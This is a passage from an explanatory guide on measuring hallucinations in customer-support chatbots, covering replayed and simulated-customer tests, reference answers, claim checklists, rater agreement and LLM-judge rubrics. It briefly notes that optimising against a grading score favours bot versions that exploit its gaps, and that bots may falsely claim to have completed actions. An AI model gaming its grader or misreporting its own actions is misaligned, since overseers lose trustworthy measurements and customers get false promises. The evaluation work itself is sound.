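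The shop needs a fresh sample of recent conversations, like the later 500 at T-Tech, to find out how the bot handles current questions. It can also hold out some test cases before anyone starts making repairs. Gupta and colleagues did this when they tuned the instructions for their judges, using 70% of the labelled examples for tuning and keeping 30% for the final measurement. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split, otherwise the team will already have seen cases almost identical to the held-out ones. The held-out set becomes less useful each time the team uses its results to choose a version.

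Variants of the test show whether a fix works beyond the original case. Some should change only Marta's wording, such as "where's my money?" Others should change the evidence, such as the product, the fee or the arrival date, with the grading standard updated to match. A bot that had only learned to say €54 would pass the first group and fail the second.

Chawla and Koul's results suggest that tests built from a single recording can protect well against the recorded incident but much less well against similar ones. They made 192 small changes to their six repaired tools, one at a time, and their tests detected 51. No test based on the same recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded request either never reached the altered code or gave the same result anyway. The remaining 31 affected only details the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes allowed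 the original unsafe action.

### Simulated customers

Replay works poorly when a conversation takes a new direction. If a new version of the bot asks Marta whether she paid by card or voucher, the log contains no answer. A simulated customer, a second language model given a background story and a goal, can supply one. It chats with the bot until the problem is resolved or the simulated customer gives up.

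The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which the support-bot company Sierra launched in June 2024. A simulated customer asks for something like a flight change or a return, and the bot has to use its tools and follow the company's policy. A program then checks whether the database ends in the right state and whether the replies include the required information. A bot could pass even if its replies also included a false statement, so measuring hallucinations would also require a judge to check the replies.

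Sierra followed τ-bench with τ²-bench in June 2025, in which the customer also has tools and the bot must explain how to use them. In March 2026, τ³-bench added voice calls and company documents. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026) describes the document tasks, where the bot has to search for the relevant procedures and some of its tools. Sierra has also corrected faulty tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which presents a similar Japanese benchmark, reports that some tasks were still unsolvable or had no single correct result. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems that build support bots, and acknowledges that its simulated people behave more simply than real clients and customers.

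Ng and colleagues built a simulation for customer complaints. They started with public complaints on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services, and had language models expand them into 14,373 detailed cases. Other models scored the cases for coherence, plausibility, detail and fit with their category, and 86.68% passed. The researchers then selected and edited 2,500 of these cases, covering 184 categories.

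The simulated customer knows the whole story but reveals it gradually. The bot sees a company record and whatever the customer has said so far. This exposes a kind of mistake that a test of a single reply might miss. In 92% of conversations, the model Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply, when the customer had revealed about a fifth of the relevant information.

To check the simulation, people with at least two years' experience in service industries rated 200 conversations. They gave the simulated customers an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism, and 85.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers also ran 100 scenarios five times with each of three bots. The average quality scores, on a five-point scale, varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06.

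Replacing the model that played the customer had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5's score rose from 2.73 to 3.23, which moved it from fifth to third of seven, while Qwen3-32B fell from third to fifth. The two best bots kept their places, and Ng and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent, but a company choosing between Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model played the customer.

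The simulation also lacks full policy manuals and working company systems, and a language model wrote the first draft of each company record. The shop would have to add its own records and rules before using such a simulation to test whether its bot gives the right refund.

### Comparing simulated customers with people

A simulated conversation can look realistic even if real customers would have behaved differently. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulators by having 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same bot each time. The bot succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

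The simulated customers were easier for the bot to handle than real ones because they tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

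Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the customer simulator moved a bot's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in four countries to do 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the bot had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of the gap on those always-failed tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers chose them for the bot's failure in all five attempts, and some of those failures were probably bad luck.

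The bot succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its results with simulated customers were further from those of the second group. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss a difference like this.

Participants in both studies were playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake, but they still provide a useful check. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare bots widely, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

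A test can also combine replay and simulation. *ReIn* (2026) keeps the first three messages of a conversation fixed and lets a simulated customer continue from there. The shop could do the same with Marta's three messages. If the new bot correctly promised €54, the simulated Marta could reply that she had paid €60 and that another employee had already agreed to refund all of it. The shop would then see whether the bot kept to the order record or agreed to the full refund.

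## Deciding what the right answer was

Marta's test case ends with a standard for judging the reply. The shop could store this standard as a reference answer, which is an example of a correct reply, or as a list of claims that a reply must or must not make. It could also store no answer and have the judge compare each reply with the evidence. The choice affects which mistakes the test can catch.

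### Reference answers

A judge with a reference answer also receives the customer's question and the bot's new reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this standard procedure, in which an ideal judge follows the reference. If the shop's reference mistakenly gave €60, a good judge would fail every bot that answered €54.

Incomplete references are a problem too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge graded 624 answers against references. It wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. If Marta's reference left out that the money goes back to her original card, a strict judge might fail a reply that correctly said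 so.

The shop could tell the judge to be lenient about extra information. *SkillEvo* (2026) does this with a judge that compares a support bot's reply with a human operator's on a 100-point scale. A reply that states a wrong rule can score at most 59, but supplementary information is not a main reason to deduct points. This avoids penalizing helpful details, but the judge could also fail to penalize the claim that Marta can collect her refund in cash at any branch, because nothing in the operator's reply contradicts it.

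### Required and forbidden claims

For Marta, the required claims would be the €54 refund, the 19 March deadline and the non-refundable delivery fee. The forbidden claims would include a €60 refund, any mention of the fraud check, and any claim that the bot has sent the money itself.

*HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy, safety and security advice, attaches points to lists like this. A reply earns up to five points for including an important fact and loses up to five for including something it should leave out. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) has a similar scheme for customer service, with 8 to 16 items per list. A reply with three correct facts and one false promise can still get a good total, so in a hallucination test the shop should count forbidden claims separately.

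A list can only forbid errors that somebody thought of. *Orbit AI* (2026), which tests systems that answer employees' questions from company data, points out that a response can contain all the expected values and still make unsupported claims. If nobody at the shop thought to forbid the line about collecting cash, a reply containing it would pass.

The list can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a τ²-bench task in which a simulated customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the others would cost. The bot correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but the program failed the reply because it was looking for "1628".

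A language model can help with the lists of facts, but it seems better at checking answers against them than at writing them. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared ways of grading answers by the facts they contain. When people wrote the list and a model only checked the answers, the results agreed better with fully human grading than when the model did both.

### The evidence alone

A judge that checks replies against the evidence doesn't need a stored answer, so the shop can use it on any conversation, including a random sample of yesterday's. It can also catch additions nobody anticipated, such as the line about collecting cash.

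The shop still has to decide which evidence to give the judge. The T-Tech benchmark gives its judge only the tool results the bot obtained while answering. If a bot correctly guessed €54 without opening Marta's order record, that judge should flag the amount, whereas a judge with the full record would pass it. The stricter check is useful because a bot that guesses will eventually give a wrong answer.

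Either version can flag true statements. In an example from *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024), a user asks what happens after clicking the salary button, and the bot correctly replies that a salary overview appears, although the documentation doesn't say so. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which concerns summaries of documents, has a separate label for statements that outside knowledge supports but the document doesn't. A support department could add a similar label and then decide which kinds of outside knowledge to allow. For example, it might let the bot say that banks are slower at weekends, but not let it state an unwritten refund rule.

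An evidence-only judge also passes replies that are faithful to the evidence but wrong or useless. The table shows how some faulty replies to Marta would fare under each of the three standards.

| Faulty reply | Reference answer | Required and forbidden claims | Evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, plus an offer of cash at any branch | Caught if the judge penalises additions | Caught if the list forbids it | Caught |
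| The general 14-day rule, with no amount or date | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| A wrong date from an outdated help article | Caught if the author knew the new rule | Caught if the author knew the new rule | Missed |
| A mention of the fraud check | Caught if the judge penalises additions | Caught | Caught if the judge also has the response rules |

An experiment by Stoianov and colleagues shows how much these blind spots can matter. They trained versions of the referral bot to score well on different standards, then graded every version with the same two judges, one for hallucinations and one for whether the bot had addressed the customer's need.

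| What the training rewarded | Answers flagged for hallucination | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the evidence supports | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Repeating everything the operator had said | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Repeating only the operator's verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Both evidence support and verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

The bot rewarded only for supported claims could score well with short replies that left part of the question unanswered. The bots rewarded only for repeating the operator's facts lost nothing by adding unsupported claims, and most of their answers contained a hallucination or broke a rule. A team that keeps choosing the version with the best test score also favors versions that benefit from gaps in the grading standard, though far less strongly than training does.

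For Marta's case, the shop could check every claim against the evidence and keep a short list of what the reply must include. Someone who knows the current rules should write the list, because no other part of the test could reveal an outdated help article.

### Why a correct operator reply can be a bad answer key

Many of the logged conversations already contain a human operator's answer that could be used as the reference, but operators can see information the bot can't. Suppose an operator had checked the payments team's internal schedule on 9 March and told Marta that the €54 would arrive on 11 March. This would have been true and more helpful than the bot's best possible answer. But if the shop used it as the reference, a bot that correctly said "by 19 March" could fail, while a bot that made up the date of 11 March would pass.

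Deleting the parts of a reply that the bot couldn't have known doesn't necessarily fix this. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite operators' replies using only supported claims, then trained a bot on the results. That bot addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained to imitate a stronger model. The researchers hadn't checked whether the rewritten replies were still useful, and they suggest that the deleted claims were sometimes the ones that resolved the request. If the shop deleted "on 11 March" from the operator's reply to Marta, the reply would give her no date. The shop would do better to write a new reference from the bot's evidence, which supports 19 March.

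### Checking 2,760 operator replies

Stoianov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check how much of the information in operators' replies was available to the bot. The model split each reply into separate factual claims and questions. It then searched the knowledge base and the recorded tool results for support, and labelled each claim as supported, partially supported or not found. For questions, it checked whether the operator had good reason to ask.

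The main run covered 2,760 replies containing 8,680 factual claims and 530 questions. The checker found full support for 74.8% of the claims and judged 93.2% of the questions justified. 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. This share is lower because replies averaged about three claims or questions each, and one unresolved item disqualified the whole reply.

The claims without full support are the roughly 2,190 mentioned earlier, and each of their three main causes calls for a different repair:

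| What was missing | Claims | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data from the tools | about 1,130 | The deadline for this customer's bonus | Extend the tools |
| A rule in the knowledge base | about 580 | How long a status update takes | Add the rule |
| Guidance on service procedures | about 480 | When support will respond | Clarify the bot's instructions |

A manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected, so these figures don't mean that operators were wrong a quarter of the time. The checker also made mistakes. The researchers had tuned it to miss as few gaps as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. In a test on 100 examples, its recall was 90% and its precision 66%.

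If those rates held for the main run, about 1,450 of the 2,190 reported gaps would be real, and the checker would have missed about 160 more. The share of claims in the operators' replies that lacked full support would then be about 19%, rather than the headline 25%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 test examples.

### From unresolved claims to repairs

One operator had told a customer that a status update could take up to 96 hours, and the checker found no such rule. In cases like this, an editor first searches the knowledge base and other company documents. If the rule is in the knowledge base, the checker missed it. If it is in a document that the bot doesn't have, the editor adds the document. If nobody has written the rule down, the editor asks the responsible team and records their answer. In this case, the editor added a sentence saying that the status changes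 within 96 hours after the customer has met all the promotion's requirements.

The right answer should come from the responsible team rather than from the operator's claim. If the operator were wrong, copying the claim would put the mistake into the official evidence, and a judge that checks answers only against that evidence would pass every bot that repeated it.

A new rule can also lead to new errors. Stoianov and colleagues give an invented example in which a bot reads the 96-hour rule and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The rule is about the status update, and the payment has a different deadline. Before the repair, a test could only have caught a bot inventing the 96 hours, but afterwards it should also check whether the bot applies them to the right event.

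After each round of repairs, the team ran the checker again on fresh conversations. It found support for 60.0% of claims and questions combined in a pilot with 200 replies, and 75.9% in the main run. Part of the rise may come from changes to the checker, because its early instructions left out the operators' questions, most of which turned out to be justified. The researchers stopped when new runs produced no new insights, rather than aiming for 100%, which may not be achievable because some customer records are still available only to operators.

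### How a support team decides

People still have to label some of the bot's replies, if only to check the language model's grades. It helps to know what the support team already counts as a right answer before writing the labelers' instructions.

In 2024, Lassche and colleagues studied what made an answer right at AFAS, a Dutch business-software company whose support staff used a bot to draft answers. They analysed about 500 drafts that staff had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection. One researcher also spent a day watching an experienced support employee work and discussing each decision. Three requirements stood out: an answer had to be true, relate to the customer's question and situation, and include everything the customer needed.

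Staff then rated some of the bot's answers for truthfulness alone, from one to five stars. They found it hard to judge truthfulness separately from the other two requirements. Some true answers got three stars or fewer because the employee knew a better solution that wasn't in the documents. Each answer had only one rater, and staff chose which answers to rate, so the ratings may not reflect the bot's usual performance.

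The researchers turned the staff's reasoning into simple automatic checks, such as whether every button mentioned in a reply appears in the documentation. In a small test, the checks gave the lowest score to 55% of the answers staff had rated one star and 12% of those rated five stars. Language models now do most of this kind of checking, but the study's way of finding the criteria is still useful. Some of the wrong answers also helped the company find mistakes in its own documentation.

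### Written guidelines

Without a shared guideline, raters can disagree about what "factual" means. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a guideline helps. The researchers work at Cresta, whose software analyses calls and chats between customers and support centres. They asked people to grade the software's claims about what had happened in a conversation, such as "the customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." These claims describe conversations, unlike a support bot's replies to customers, and grading them takes more interpretation than checking a refund amount against an order record.

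The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label, and 1 when they always agree. Without a guideline, two raters had a kappa of 0.28. The researchers then wrote a guideline that divided each claim into parts. Raters first checked concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist, then the descriptions, the customer's feelings or choices, and finally the relationship between the parts (whether the customer chose the plan because of the dentist). A claim was factual only if every part passed. With this guideline, kappa rose to 0.58.

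Agreement rose again, to 0.82, after the researchers discussed the disagreements and removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. One such claim described a customer as frustrated, when the customer had written that they were concerned about a missing insurance card. The finished dataset has 410 claims, 345 factual and 65 not. Another 84 were too ambiguous to include.

Removing ambiguous cases makes sense for testing whether a judge can recognise clear errors, but the final kappa describes only the remaining cases. A support department that did the same would learn little about how its judge handles the ambiguous replies that customers receive.

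For the kettle case, a guideline might list what raters should check, including the amount, the deadline, the event from which the deadline runs, and each action the bot says it has taken. It should also specify which records raters may use. At T-Tech, the raters whose labels were used to check the hallucination judge had live company data and full customer records, while the judge was given only what the bot had retrieved. To avoid confusing support with truth, the shop could ask raters separately whether the stored evidence supports the reply and whether the reply is true. If the reply is supported but false, the shop probably needs to correct a document rather than the bot.

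### How many raters have to agree

Even with a good guideline, raters miss errors and raise false alarms, so companies often use several raters for each answer. They then need a rule for combining the votes. An answer might count as wrong if any rater flags it, or only if most do.

The difference can be large. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 answers are wrong. Each of three raters notices a wrong answer 70% of the time and mistakenly flags an acceptable one 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

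| Rule | Wrong answers caught | Acceptable answers labelled wrong | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags it | 49 of 50 | 135 of 950 | 18% |
| At least two flag it | 39 of 50 | 7 of 950 | 5% |

The majority rule gives nearly the right total here, partly because the misses and false alarms almost cancel out. It does much worse on subtle errors. If each rater noticed a wrong answer only 30% of the time, the majority rule would catch about 11 of the 50, and the "any rater" rule would catch about 33.

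T-Tech used both kinds of rule. For the labels used to check its hallucination judge, three people reviewed each answer, with up to two more if they disagreed, and an answer counted as wrong if anyone flagged it. Stoianov and colleagues chose this rule so that the judge would miss as few errors as possible. In the data they used to develop the judge, only one person had flagged 26–30% of the answers labelled wrong, so a rule requiring two flags would not have counted those as wrong.

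In its quality reviews of live conversations, the company recorded an error only if at least three of five assessors chose the same error category. The assessors had passed an exam on examples with known answers, and they didn't know which version of the bot had written each reply. About 95% of the items reached the required agreement. A strict rule like this makes the list of errors more dependable, but it is more likely to leave out an error that only one careful assessor noticed.

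Raters should also record which statement they object to and why. Two people can flag the same reply for different reasons, and a vote alone doesn't show this. Recorded reasons also let researchers check the labels later, as T-Tech did when it traced some flags to currency symbols that its labelling software had garbled. Reasons can improve the guideline too. The assessors who reviewed 674 of the referral bot's answers left written comments, and the researchers turned these into 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring errors, leaving out matters of taste such as complaints about greetings.

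### Replies with more than one defensible rating

Suppose the bot tells Marta, "Your refund is on its way and will reach your card by 19 March." The order record lists the refund as pending. One rater flags the reply because "on its way" suggests that the shop has already sent the money. Another accepts it because the shop is processing the refund and the date is right. Both readings are reasonable, and a third rater would create a majority without showing that the other reading was wrong.

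Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing raters to choose a single label when more than one is reasonable can lead a company to pick the wrong judge. People and language models may agree that both labels are reasonable but tend to pick different ones when they have to choose, and the comparison then counts that difference as a mistake.

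For example, suppose the shop has 100 replies, of which 60 are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly wrong and 20 could go either way. Its raters accept all 20 ambiguous replies. Judge A gets every clear case right but flags the ambiguous replies, so it agrees with the raters on 80 of the 100. Judge B accepts the ambiguous replies but misses 10 of the clearly wrong ones, so it agrees on 90. The shop would choose judge B, even though judge A catches twice as many clear errors.

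Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced labels gave results up to 31% worse than their method, which lets raters select every label they consider reasonable. The tasks concerned qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity rather than customer support. The existing datasets contained only forced labels, so the researchers simulated how often people would have accepted a second label. The experiments show that the problem can be serious, but they did not measure how common it is in support conversations.

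The simplest remedy they suggest is to tell raters how to handle ambiguous cases, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. The shop could also decide that "on its way" is acceptable only after the payment has left, which would settle this reply and others like it. If the shop already has thousands of forced labels, it doesn't have to collect them all again. In the experiments, asking for both kinds of rating on 100 items worked almost as well as having full information.

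Sometimes the company's policy itself is ambiguous. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench had more than one defensible outcome. In two of them, a customer complained about a delayed flight, and the policy allowed compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. The bots took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, so they withheld the compensation, but the correct outcome in the answer key was to pay it. Three models attempted both of these tasks four times each, and only 1 of the 24 attempts passed.

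The ambiguous tasks also distorted the comparison between models. GPT-5, the best of the three, passed 64.5% of its attempts on the other tasks but 32.1% on these seven, while the other two models' scores each differed by about 5 percentage points between the two sets. Leaving out the seven tasks would have widened GPT-5's lead over the second-placed model from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Seven tasks are too few to estimate how large the effect would be on other tests.

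The later τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer with a basic economy ticket, which can't be modified, may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. The revised answer key allows this in one task and refuses it in the other. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy instead, which would settle both tasks and any future ones that depend on the same rule.

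## How a language model grades an answer

Once the shop has decided what counts as a right answer, it has to write instructions for the judge that reflect that decision. The judge reads a set of documents, applies a rubric and returns a verdict. Choices at each of these steps can change the measured hallucination rate, even if the bot's replies stay the same.

### What the judge reads and returns

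T-Tech's hallucination judge receives the conversation, the business rules, descriptions of the bot's tools, the results those tools returned, and the bot's final answer. Stoianov and colleagues instruct it to use the conversation only to understand the request, not as evidence. Marta, for example, asked when her €60 would arrive, so a judge that treated her message as evidence would find support for the false promise of €60. An early version of T-Tech's judge did treat conversations as evidence, and the researchers corrected its instructions.

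Ignoring what the customer wrote causes the opposite mistake, in which the judge flags correct details as hallucinations. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints. It flagged an email address in a draft letter because the address wasn't in the legal documents, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. The judge needs instructions to accept customers' messages as a source for their own details, such as email addresses, but not for the shop's refund rules.

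A verdict without an explanation is hard for a person to check. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, the judge fills in a fixed form with its scores, a yes-or-no flag for whether the model falsely claimed to have completed an action, and a short explanation that cites particular turns. The judge is never shown which model wrote the replies. The HalluDetect judge quotes each suspect sentence and gives a reason.

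### A sample rubric

Suppose a new version of the shop's bot tells Marta: "We received your kettle on 5 March. You'll get €54 back by 19 March, or you can collect the money in cash at any branch." The shop could give its judge this rubric:

1. List every factual claim in the reply. Skip greetings, questions and offers of help.
2. Compare each claim with the help article and the tool results. Mark it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". Simple arithmetic on dates and amounts is allowed.
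3. Accept the customer's messages as evidence only for personal details such as an email address.
4. If the bot claims to have done something, look for a successful tool call that did it.
5. If a record that the bot used is missing from the file, mark the claims that depend on it "cannot assess".
6. Check that the reply explains that the delivery fee is not refundable, and that it doesn't mention the fraud check.
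7. Flag the reply if any claim is contradicted or not found, or if the reply fails step 6. Quote the words at fault.

The reply contains four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The shop received the kettle on 5 March | Order record | Supported |
| The refund is €54 | Order record | Supported |
| The refund will arrive by 19 March | Order record and the 14-day rule in the article | Supported |
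| Marta can collect the money in cash at any branch | None | Not found |

The judge should flag the reply because of the cash offer. The reply also fails step 6, because it doesn't mention the delivery fee. The table can't show that omission, since it lists only what the bot wrote.

### The supported share of claims

Three of the four claims have support, which gives the reply a score of 75%:

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the reply}}$$

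Researchers also call this factual precision, or faithfulness when the evidence is text the bot retrieved. FActScore (Min et al., 2023), an influential early version, splits a long generated text into short facts and checks each one against a knowledge source. RAGAS (Es et al., 2024) measures whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved evidence and needs no reference answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) describes several successors, including SAFE, which checks claims by searching for evidence, and VeriFact, which adds a list of expected facts so that it can also measure what an answer leaves out.

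The score depends on how the judge divides the text into claims. If it treated "€54 back by 19 March" as one claim, Marta's reply would have two supported claims out of three, or 67%. Models seem able to split text without distorting it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer and three that the model had missed. But the same text can be split accurately into fewer or more claims, so the shop should use the same splitting instructions when it compares two bots.

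The share of supported claims is undefined for a reply that makes no claims, because the formula would divide by zero. Giving such a reply full marks would reward a bot for avoiding claims. When T-Tech used claim-level scores to train its referral bot, it capped the precision score of these replies at 0.6.

The final version of that training score combined the supported share, *p*, with coverage, *c*, the share of the operator's verified claims that also appeared in the bot's reply. Before bonuses and penalties, the score was *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*). A fully supported reply scored 0.3 if it covered none of the operator's claims, 0.65 if it covered half, and 1 if it covered all of them. An earlier version used the harmonic mean of *p* and *c*, which is zero whenever coverage is zero, however accurate the reply. Switching to the new formula, with the bonus and rule penalty unchanged, cut the share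 of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%. The researchers explain the drop by saying that under the harmonic mean, greater accuracy did little to raise the score of a reply with low coverage.

### Grading whole replies or single claims

Grading an answer claim by claim isn't always more accurate than giving a single verdict on the whole answer, though it looks more careful. Zhang compared four judge designs, using the same models and similarly detailed instructions. The first split the answer into claims and looked for each one in a reference answer. The second split the reference answer into claims and checked whether the answer covered them. The third did both, and the fourth graded the whole answer against a rubric without listing claims.

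The designs graded two kinds of faulty answer, each mixed with an equal number of good ones. On TruthfulQA, the faulty answers were mostly common misconceptions. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, they left out half of the expected content. GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge was as follows:

| What the judge did | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Omissions (ASQA) |
|---|---|---|
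| Split the answer into claims | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| Split the reference into claims | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% |
| Graded the whole answer | 96.8% | 72.0% |

When GPT-4.1 split only the answer, it recognised 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. Each claim in those answers had support, and the procedure did not require the judge to list what was missing. When GPT-4.1 split the reference, it recognised 87%, but processed about 28% more text than in whole-answer grading. On misconceptions, splitting the answer was slightly better than whole-answer grading for all four judge models Zhang tried, though for two of them the difference could easily be due to chance.

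The test favours judges that are strict about omissions, because the good answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones had been shortened by a program. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive, splitting the reference became the least accurate of the three designs compared, though only by a few answers. A support team therefore has to decide which omissions count as errors before it picks a design. The sample rubric checks every claim in the reply but treats only the omission of one particular fact as an error.

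T-Tech grades whole answers in its benchmark and used claim-level scores only for training. Using different scores makes it harder for the bot to do well on the benchmark by exploiting quirks of its training score, although GPT-5.5 did the grading for both.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and five-point scores

Some judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A score can distinguish a small error from a serious one, but choosing the exact score is harder. For example, it may be unclear whether the reply with the cash offer should get a 2 or a 3 for accuracy. In *Autorubric* (2026), the model Gemini-3-Flash graded 100 items. It matched the expected grade 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, but only 44% of the time on criteria with graded scales. On those scales, 87% of its scores were within one step of the expected grade. The two kinds of criteria also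 measured different qualities, so the paper cautions against assuming that yes-or-no questions are always best.

For teams that do want a scale, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three rating scales. Twelve people and six language models rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The study didn't include yes-or-no verdicts. On open-ended tasks, a model's scores on one scale didn't convert directly to another, so a team that switched from the 0–10 scale to the 0–5 scale couldn't simply halve its old scores to compare them with new ones.

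Another option is to replace a broad score with several yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a large example, the medical test HealthBench, with 48,562 such criteria written by physicians. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions, replaced general scores with a fixed checklist for each question, though its judges could also give half marks. The correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. This shows that the judges became more consistent with each other, but not that the checklists were good, since all the judges could be applying the same bad one.

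### Grading with and without a reference answer

A reference answer also helps judges agree with each other. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open-source judges agreed 76.6% of the time without a reference and 81.4% with one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a separate RAGAS measure for grading an answer against a reference. The judge gets two prompts, which present the answer and the reference in different orders, and each time it gives 0 points for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. The program divides each score by 4 and averages the results. If the reply that omitted Marta's delivery fee got a 2 and a 4, its final score would be 0.75.

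Judges that rate a single answer without a reference tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes this to most answers looking good in isolation. Evidence can replace a reference for some grading criteria but not all. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies, using the text the chatbot had retrieved. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score for whether that text supported the answers was 1.67, close to the human raters' 1.63. Its average for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from the human raters.

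Judges don't always rely on the reference they are given, either. When Zhang swapped in the reference for a different question, at most 5% of verdicts on the misconceptions changed, compared with 34–50% on ASQA. The judges' training data probably included the misconceptions. No model's training data can have included the size of Marta's refund, so a judge in customer support depends much more on the file it receives.

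### When the judge cannot tell

If the order record is missing from that file, the judge cannot check the €54. Marking the claim "not found" would count a gap in the shop's data as the bot's error, and passing it would be a guess. A "cannot assess" verdict avoids both problems. That verdict should not apply to the cash offer, because the judge has everything the bot retrieved and none of it mentions branches. The rubric should flag the offer as unsupported.

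To test whether its judge uses this verdict properly, a shop can remove the evidence the judge needs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) did this with 300 general claims, replacing the relevant passages with ones collected for other claims. A small judge still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims, and a larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the judges already knew the facts or found hints in the other passages, but a judge guessing about a customer's refund would have neither advantage.

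Judges can also be too strict about evidence. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), they sometimes answer "not enough information" because of this strictness rather than a lack of evidence. For instance, human annotators accepted that a film described as science fiction was not horror, but the judge required a passage that explicitly ruled out horror.

Some judges gave overall verdicts that contradicted their own findings, such as "supported" when every passage the judge had assessed refuted the claim. This happened in 27 cases across ten judges, and working out the verdict from the individual findings would have given the correct label in 19 of them. This is a good reason to have the judge fill in the claim table and let a simple program decide whether to flag the reply.

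Letting the judge look things up can also reduce unanswerable cases. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge confined to the supplied text can't confirm facts about the outside world, such as whether an action took effect. The shop could give its judge read-only access to the saved export of Marta's records. But that judge would also pass a correct guess, so the rubric would still need a separate check of what the bot had looked up.

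### From wrong claims to wrong replies

A company can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of replies that contain at least one wrong claim. Suppose each claim has the same probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a claim is right is then $1-e$, and the probability that all *n* claims in a reply are right is $(1-e)^n$. The probability that the reply contains at least one error is therefore

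$$1-(1-e)^n$$

| Claims that are wrong | Claims per reply | Replies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 19% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 3.85% | 13 | 40% |

The bot in the last row makes 23% fewer errors per claim than the one above it, but it makes 30% more claims, so just as many of its replies contain an error. GPT-5.5 similarly improved much more per claim than per response on conversations that OpenAI's users had flagged.

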